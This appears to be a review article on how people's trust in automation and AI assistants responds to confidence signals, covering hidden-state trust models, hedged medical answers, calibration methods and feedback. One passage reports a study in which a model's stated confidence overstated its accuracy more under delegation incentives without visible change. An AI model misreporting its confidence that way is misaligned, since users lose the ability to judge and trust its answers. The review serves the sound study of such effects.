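The bar is the closest thing here to a graded confidence signal, because a reading far from the threshold suggests stronger evidence than one near it. Participants could use the thermal images to check the recommendation themselves.

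The model has two hidden states, trust and workload, and each can be low or high. Trust affects only whether the participant agrees with the recommendation, and workload affects only how long the answer takes. The chance of moving between states depends on the current recommendation, whether the last one was right, and the level of transparency, which makes 12 combinations. Akash and colleagues removed 25 of the 221 participants for very slow responses, then estimated the probabilities that best explained the remaining data.

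According to the fitted model, a participant with high trust agrees with the robot 97.9% of the time, and one with low trust disagrees 99.7% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the following estimates after a single response:

| Chance of high trust before the response | After agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 7.9% |

One response almost completely overrides the earlier estimate. In practice, "high trust" in this model means little more than "agrees with the current recommendation".

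### How transparency moved the state

In the model, the chance of high trust starts at 87%. After that, the effect of transparency depended on the situation. In three of the four combinations of recommendation and past experience, high transparency was the most likely level to turn high trust into low, and low transparency was the least likely to turn low trust into high. The exception was a heavy-armour recommendation just after the robot had been wrong. When the robot recommended heavy armour, the display with the danger bar was the most likely to restore high trust. Akash and colleagues conclude that transparency doesn't simply raise or lower trust.

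But participants who saw thermal images could notice that a recommendation was wrong and reject it. The model would count this as a move to low trust, even if they were glad the robot provided such useful images.

The type of recommendation mattered a great deal too. When the robot recommended heavy armour, the chance of high trust was above 91%, whatever the participant's trust had been before. Akash and colleagues describe this as over-trust in a low-risk situation and attribute it to caution. The costs of each choice suggest that trust may have had little to do with it. For a robot that is right 70% of the time, the expected search times are:

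| Robot recommends | Follow the advice | Reject the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 23 = 17 seconds |

A supervisor who has no thermal images and wants to finish quickly should wear heavy armour every time, unless she thinks the robot's light-armour advice is right more than 80% of the time. If she always wears heavy armour, she will agree with every heavy-armour recommendation and reject every light-armour one. The model would then estimate that her trust jumped between high and low, even if her opinion of the robot never changed.

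The workload estimates have a similar problem. The model treats answers faster than about 1.2 seconds as a sign of low workload and slower ones as a sign of high workload, but a slow answer could also come from doubt about the robot. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that trust and workload may affect each other, but their model doesn't allow for this.

### A rule for how much to show

Akash and colleagues used the model to choose the level of transparency on each trial. The computer first updates its estimates of trust and workload from the participant's last answer. It then considers the robot's new recommendation and whether the previous one was right. For each level of transparency, it calculates the expected reward over the current and later trials, and it chooses the level with the highest. The reward combines two goals:

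Reward = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × response-time reward

The decision reward is the negative of the search time, including any time lost to injury. The response-time reward is the negative of the time taken to answer. A higher ζ therefore puts more weight on good decisions and less on quick ones.

The rule doesn't try to maximize trust. With ζ at 0.50, it mostly uses the danger bar and never shows the thermal images, because people take too long to examine them. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, it shows the images when the estimated chance of high trust is very high, so that participants don't follow the robot when it is wrong.

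Two further experiments, with 100 and 97 participants after exclusions, tested the rule. Among the fixed levels, high transparency led to the best decisions but the slowest answers. The adaptive versions fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency in both decision quality and speed. With ζ at 0.91, for example, participants made better decisions than with the danger bar alone but took longer to answer.

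The rule therefore lets designers trade speed against accuracy, but it did not beat the best fixed display on either. Switching between low and high transparency at random would probably produce intermediate results too. Akash and colleagues did not compare their rule with random switching, or with a rule that ignored the trust estimate and used only the robot's recommendation. So the experiments don't show that estimating trust made any difference.

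No one checked the estimated trust against ratings, either. The three experiments recorded choices and response times, and Akash and colleagues rely on other studies for the link between trust and compliance. In Patton and Wickens's review, that link looks much weaker. Yuh and Jain (2021), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-Confidence Dynamics*, extend the approach by adding the supervisor's self-confidence as a hidden state, and suggest that later algorithms could include self-reported data.

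Asking participants to rate their trust on a few random trials would test whether the model predicts those ratings better than their last choice does. If it doesn't, the hidden state adds nothing to a record of when they agreed with the automation.

### Predicting trust from performance

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by fitting its model to participants' reports of their trust. The 51 participants supervised a group of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors. They could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably. They also solved subtraction problems.

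Participants first completed a 14-item trust questionnaire. During the search, they reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and each rise or fall changed the recorded value by 5 percentage points. If 45 seconds passed without a report, the simulation paused until they gave one. Reporting changes is less demanding than giving a rating every few seconds, but the model still has to be trained on these reports.

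The basic equation resembles Lee and Moray's:

Trust(next) = A × Trust(now) + B × Performance(now) + G

Performance is the recent rate of finding survivors compared with a longer-term rate. The model is called switched linear because it uses one set of values for A, B and G when the recent rate is below the longer-term rate and another when it is above. Bad performance can therefore affect trust more than good performance does. Other rules keep trust between 0% and 100%.

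Across all participants, B was 13.6 for bad performance and 11.1 for good performance, while A and G were almost the same. This asymmetry is much smaller than in the memory task by Yang and colleagues, but the average combines very different people. Williams and colleagues sorted participants into an "ambivalent" group (59%), a "pessimistic" group that lost trust quickly and regained it slowly (33%), and an "optimistic" group that did the reverse (8%, or about four people).

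In the pessimistic group, B is oddly negative for both good and bad performance, so better performance within each range predicts slightly lower trust. These participants may have been reacting to something other than the rate of finding survivors.

Williams and colleagues fitted the model to one session and tested it on the next. When each group had its own model, the largest prediction error in a group was smaller than the largest error across all participants with a single shared model. But part of this improvement comes simply from comparing fewer people, because the largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among 51, even if the model is no better.

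The approach could be useful for studying confidence signals because its measure of trust doesn't depend on whether people follow advice. The display distinguished between suspected and confirmed survivors, which is a simple graded signal, but the model uses only the number of survivors found. Estimating the signal's effect would require another term for what the display showed, and reports close enough together to separate the response to "suspected" from the response to what happened next.

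### Eye movements, skin responses and brain waves

Physiological measures are appealing because they don't depend on what the supervisor decides. Eye movements have the most direct connection to trust, since someone who trusts an aid should need to watch it less. In Patton's review, the average correlation between trust and looking at the automation was −0.31. By the same calculation as before, guesses based on looking about whether a person's trust was above or below the median would be right about 60% of the time. The average comes from only three correlations in two experiments, one with 35 people and one with six. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* also describes findings on this relationship as scarce.

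Eye movements also change with workload. In an experiment by Zhang and Yang that Patton describes, people looked less at the automated task as their workload rose, although their trust did not change. A system that inferred higher trust from less looking would have reported an increase that didn't happen. Karpinsky and others found that people both looked less at the automated task and trusted it less as workload rose, so the same system would have reported an increase in trust when trust had fallen.

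Less is certain about the other measures. Researchers have used heart rate and sweating, measured by skin conductance, as signs of trust, but both also respond to effort and surprise. R&D World reports that Akash, Hu, Reid and Jain analysed brain waves continuously, rather than only after a particular event. This could help track trust between ratings, but it does not by itself show that brain waves measure trust.

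Surprise is especially hard to separate from trust, because an aid's mistake often surprises the supervisor and lowers her trust at the same moment. If researchers train a program to distinguish trials with good advice from trials with bad advice and call its output "trust", the program may have learned to detect surprise, even if it is right 90% of the time. A graded signal makes this problem worse because a false "danger" should be more surprising than a false "warning". The program's output could then show a larger loss of trust after a false "danger" even if trust fell equally after both.

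To tell whether a measure reflects surprise or distrust, an experimenter would need events that surprise people without giving them a reason to distrust the aid, such as an unexpected sound from another machine. Changing the difficulty of a second task while the aid stays the same would show how much of the measure reflects workload.

### The same choices with and without a change in trust

A hidden-state model can give misleading estimates of trust when automation signals its confidence, as the vehicle task by Tatasciore and colleagues shows. Participants agreed with about 86% of the highly confident recommendations and 63% of the somewhat confident ones. With the response probabilities from the armour experiment, these figures imply high trust on 88% of highly confident trials and 64% of somewhat confident trials. The model's estimate of trust would therefore rise and fall with the confidence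 label.

The model would give the same result for supervisors whose trust never changed but who knew that the labels stood for 90% and 60%. In the model, labels can affect choices only through trust, so it counts any effect they have on choices as an effect on trust. More data would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't solve this problem.

Akash and colleagues' model is even less informative about the danger bar, because it has one set of probabilities for the whole medium-transparency display, whatever the bar's reading. It can estimate how people behave when the display includes the bar, but not whether a high reading affects them differently from a low one.

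Behaviour could still provide indirect evidence of trust if a label's effect carries over to the next trial. If a "highly confident" label raises trust and some of that trust lasts, the supervisor should also agree more readily on the next trial, whereas a label that affects only the current choice should have no such after-effect. Researchers could test this in the vehicle task by comparing trials that follow different labels, matched on the current label and on whether the aid was right on the previous trial. They would need ratings to confirm that any after-effect was trust and not a habit of agreeing. Even if they found no after-effect, trust might have risen for a few seconds and returned to its earlier level once the supervisor saw the result.

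## Do the findings hold for AI assistants that state their own confidence?

People treat an AI assistant's stated confidence much as they treat the levels of an alarm. They accept confident answers more readily and check hesitant ones more often. There is less reason to think trust changes the same way after mistakes. In most alarm studies, people learned within seconds whether the alarm was right, whereas someone who asks an assistant such as ChatGPT about a medicine may never find out whether the answer was right.

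### How an assistant differs from an alarm

AI assistants run on large language models, which can express confidence in ordinary language, so a user (the supervisor, in this case) sees far more than three or four levels. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". The paper's percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

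Numerical confidence can also be ambiguous. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about displays such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One user assumed that high confidence meant the assistant had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

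An alarm also detects one kind of event, while an AI assistant may correct an essay and then plan a holiday. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people used one assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. People whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. A mistake about grammar can therefore lower a user's opinion of the travel advice.

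### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence signal from an AI assistant is to ask it to give a percentage or describe its certainty in words along with its answer. This works with any model. But the stated confidence is also generated text, and it may not match the model's accuracy.

Another method estimates confidence from the model's own probabilities. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, rescaled to add up to one, can serve as its confidence in each answer. Open questions are harder because the probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its truth. A model might divide its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing.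 In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it was true or false, and using the probability of "true" as the model's confidence.

Designers can also estimate confidence by asking the model the same question several times and counting how many answers agree. If seven out of ten agree, the confidence is 70%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which tests an assistant that adapts to its user's current level of trust, found that this method gave better calibrated figures than asking the model how sure it was. But it takes several times as much computing, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time, which gives a wrong answer a high confidence figure.

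*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how much the method of obtaining a confidence signal matters. It compared signals for the same 554 moves that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made in a collaborative puzzle. The raw token probabilities were far too high. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides the model's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Here the constant was 16.5, which would turn a confidence of 99.99% into 64% if there were only two possible moves. Asking the model separately for its belief gave the best combination of calibration and ability to tell good moves from bad.

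How well an AI assistant's stated confidence matches its accuracy can also depend on the situation. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a model answering multiple-choice maths questions stated an average confidence of 82.2% and was right 72.6% of the time. The incentives in a delegation game doubled this gap from 9.6 to 19.2 points. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%, accuracy was 86.8% outside the game and 74.0% inside it. The stated figures were almost identical in both settings, so a user could not have noticed the difference in accuracy from them.

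An assistant can also decline to answer, which is in effect a confidence signal with two levels, but many models rarely do. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, scores them on 3,000 open questions and reports a "hallucination rate", the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining. In September 2026, the firm reported that this rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The share of a model's answers that are wrong can be much lower than this rate, because the rate leaves out the questions it answered correctly. For example, a model with a 51% rate that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly would guess wrongly on about 20 and decline about 20, so about 20 of its 80 answers would be wrong. The rate doesn't measure how sure the wrong answers sounded.

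### Hesitant answers to medical questions

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on hedging. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Most also saw an AI assistant's answers, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges gave no information about accuracy.

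| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the assistant's answer | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Confidence in the assistant's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that it is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Intention to use it (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

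First-person hedges made people significantly less likely to agree with the assistant, less confident in its answers and less inclined to use it, but significantly more accurate. They did not significantly change people's belief that the assistant was trustworthy. General hedges did not significantly change any of these measures.

Participants rated their confidence in the assistant's answer to every question. In the first-person group, confidence was 3.44 for hedged answers and 3.88 for unhedged ones. As with alarms and vehicle labels, this is evidence that a signal changes what people expect of a single output. Participants completed the two trust scales only at the end, so the scales can't show whether trust in the assistant also changed from answer to answer.

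Agreement also changed much less than one would expect from the figures for individual phrases. People who can check a hesitant answer against other evidence may end up agreeing with it. Participants in the first-person group did their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

### What models know and what people think they know

Hedging helps only if it appears on the answers that are more likely to be wrong, and models have some of the information needed to do this. Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct, judging only from its written explanation. For both these estimates and the model's internal confidence, they measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. Across three models, the figure was 75% to 78% for internal confidence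 but only 59% to 60% for people who read the models' normal explanations.

In a second experiment, explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. People gave higher estimates after more confident wording and after longer explanations, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation after "I'm not sure" may therefore partly offset the warning. This doesn't happen with an alarm, because its "danger" message is always the same length.

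People's judgements were better calibrated when the researchers kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. This was a simulation using existing data, so no participant worked with an assistant whose hedges were consistently informative. People who did might learn to pay more attention to the hedges.

More detailed displays have not done much better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people answered medical questions and saw one confidence score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, highlighting on uncertain words, or no confidence information. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or trust at the end of the session. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement from 67% to 73%, and scores for each step made people less likely to follow the links provided (32% against 56%). The step scores reduced checking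 overall, whereas alarm designers had hoped that graded signals would direct it to the doubtful cases. People may have checked less because a diagram of the reasoning looked like a check that someone had already done.

### Trust before and after the answer is known

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the response to the signal from the response to the result. The 5,151 participants each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and for most participants the screenshot also indicated high or low confidence. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust the chatbot's responses, learned whether the answer was right, and rated their trust again. Nobody gave a rating before seeing the signal, but random assignment makes the groups comparable.

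Before people saw the result, they generally gave more favourable ratings when the assistant stated high confidence, though the effects were small. For example, they rated the accuracy of the answer at 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

After the result, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The drop was about three times as large as the rise, as in the memory task by Yang and colleagues. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence. The effect of the confidence level also depended on whether the answer was right (p = 0.025), and Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors cause especially large drops. This agrees with the betting game by Dhuliawala and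 colleagues, in which a few confident errors did lasting damage to trust.

However, some of the extra fall may only have removed trust that high confidence had added before the result. Similarly, the type of display had small effects on trust before the result and no significant effect afterwards. The experiment is good evidence that displays can change trust for a moment, but each person saw only one answer, so it can't show how trust changes over a series of answers.

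### Trust over several conversations

Most experiments that follow people for longer have not varied the assistant's stated confidence. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. In one experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. Among students who disagreed with it, the always-right assistant persuaded over 80% in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. For the always-wrong assistant, the share fell from 56% to 35%.

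Feedback made this learning possible. Without it, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. These figures measure persuasion, and the students rated the assistant itself only once, at the end.

*Authorship Drift* (2026) did measure trust repeatedly, as people wrote with an assistant's help. Trust rose by 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, while people's confidence in their own ability fell at nearly the same rate. Trust rose mainly among people who began with low trust. Part of the rise may be statistical, since people who give an unusually low first rating tend to give a more typical one later. Still, trust can apparently grow even in a task like writing, where there is no right answer to show people.

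*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the experiment with grammar, travel and pictures, in which people estimated the assistant's future accuracy after each of 30 trials with feedback. On average, they changed their estimates by about half as much as Bayes' rule recommends. But 67% of the ratings didn't change, and the rest changed by almost the full amount. The unchanged ratings could reflect fixed beliefs, rounding or boredom. An average change of two points may come from a few large changes among many ratings that stayed the same, which matters for any study of small effects of a confidence signal.

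The experiments differ in when they asked about the assistant:

| Study | Varied stated confidence | When people judged the assistant | Feedback on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Liao and colleagues | Yes | Once, at the end | No |
| *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* | Yes | Once, at the end | No |
| Warren and colleagues | Yes | Before and after one result | Yes |
| Jones and colleagues | No | Once, at the end | Some groups |
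| *Authorship Drift* | No | Repeatedly | No right answer |
| *The Belief Update Gate* | No | After every trial | Yes |

None of these experiments both varied stated confidence and followed trust in the assistant over many answers.

The gap is wider for AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software with little human input. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. The participants' confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) asked employees of a technology firm to verify an agent's work after it had finished. This is a common way to supervise agents, but it doesn't show how trust develops during the task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for studies that follow users' trust over time,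 and suggests testing whether reliability figures based on an agent's measured performance would serve users better than the agent's own statements.

### Which findings depend on feedback?

People's immediate response to a confidence signal should carry over from the laboratory to AI assistants, since it requires no feedback. From the first trial, people in the study by Li and Steyvers expected higher confidence to mean higher accuracy. Users of language models likewise trust hedged answers less.

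In Li and Steyvers' study, one group worked with an overconfident aid. These participants believed 62% of its wrong answers over the first ten trials, but only 19% over the last ten. In the fitted model, this change comes largely from a fall in baseline trust, which dropped most sharply after errors. The result suggests that users could learn to distrust an overconfident assistant, but each participant was told 50 times, immediately after answering, whether the aid had been right. Few users of an assistant get such frequent and immediate feedback.

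A rough calculation shows how much unnoticed errors could matter. With the typical gain of 1.5 points and loss of 4.3 from the memory task, trust holds steady when a person notices an error on about 26% of trials. If a user noticed only half of an assistant's errors and took the rest of its answers to be right, the assistant could be wrong about 52% of the time before her trust began to fall. If she noticed only a quarter of the errors, her trust would rise even if every answer were wrong. Real users are probably less credulous, but the result of Jones and colleagues without feedback is consistent with this pattern.

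Patchy feedback could also make a worthless confidence signal look useful. In the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, half of the hedged answers were wrong, and so were half of the others. People ran searches for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the rest. If every search showed whether the answer was right, they would have found errors in 17% of the hedged answers and about 12% of the others. The hedged answers would seem less accurate only because people checked them more often. A user trying to work out whether confidence labels are honest, like the supervisor in the earlier example, would get misleading evidence that they are.

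Users also have to discover a confident error before it can cause the larger loss of trust. If confidence discourages checking, they will discover fewer of the errors that should damage their trust most. Software agents are a partial exception because programs sometimes fail visibly. But participants in *Looks Fine to Me* ran tests and inspected outputs without ever producing the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, so even users who check may not get the feedback that participants in an alarm study receive automatically.

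### Should assistants admit doubt?

The main argument for stating uncertainty is that users otherwise accept too many wrong answers. A standing disclaimer is a poor substitute because it applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to accept. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), general warnings about risk lowered people's trust in language models for health information but barely changed their confidence in deciding when to use them.

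The worry is that users will also discount answers that are hesitant but right, as some pilots did when they rejected all low-confidence advice. Kim, Liao and colleagues' results allow an estimate of this cost:

| Type of hedge | Users right when the assistant was right | Users right when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 93% without the hedge, 89% with it | 44% without the hedge, 52% with it |
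| General | 95% without the hedge, 83% with it | 33% without the hedge, 48% with it |

First-person hedges lead people to make about 4 fewer correct decisions per 100 when the assistant's answer is right, and about 8 more per 100 when it is wrong. They therefore improve accuracy overall if the answer has more than about a 30% chance of being wrong, compared with about 44% for general hedges. An assistant that is right nine times in ten would make people's decisions less accurate by hedging at random. It should hedge only the answers it is most likely to get wrong, which requires reasonable calibration. These estimates are only a guide because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions.

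They also treat all mistakes as equally serious. If accepting a wrong medical answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, a first-person hedge is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds about 8%. Warren and colleagues suggest for a similar reason that assistants should err on the side of low confidence. But users would need feedback to learn that such an assistant was better than it claimed, and frequent hedging may put them off. One participant in the medical experiment found the assistant too "non-committal" to trust.

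The balance also depends on whether the user has a better source of answers than the assistant. In the medical experiment, people without an assistant searched for themselves and got 74% of the questions right. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants answered specialised multiple-choice questions and mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to the same questions.
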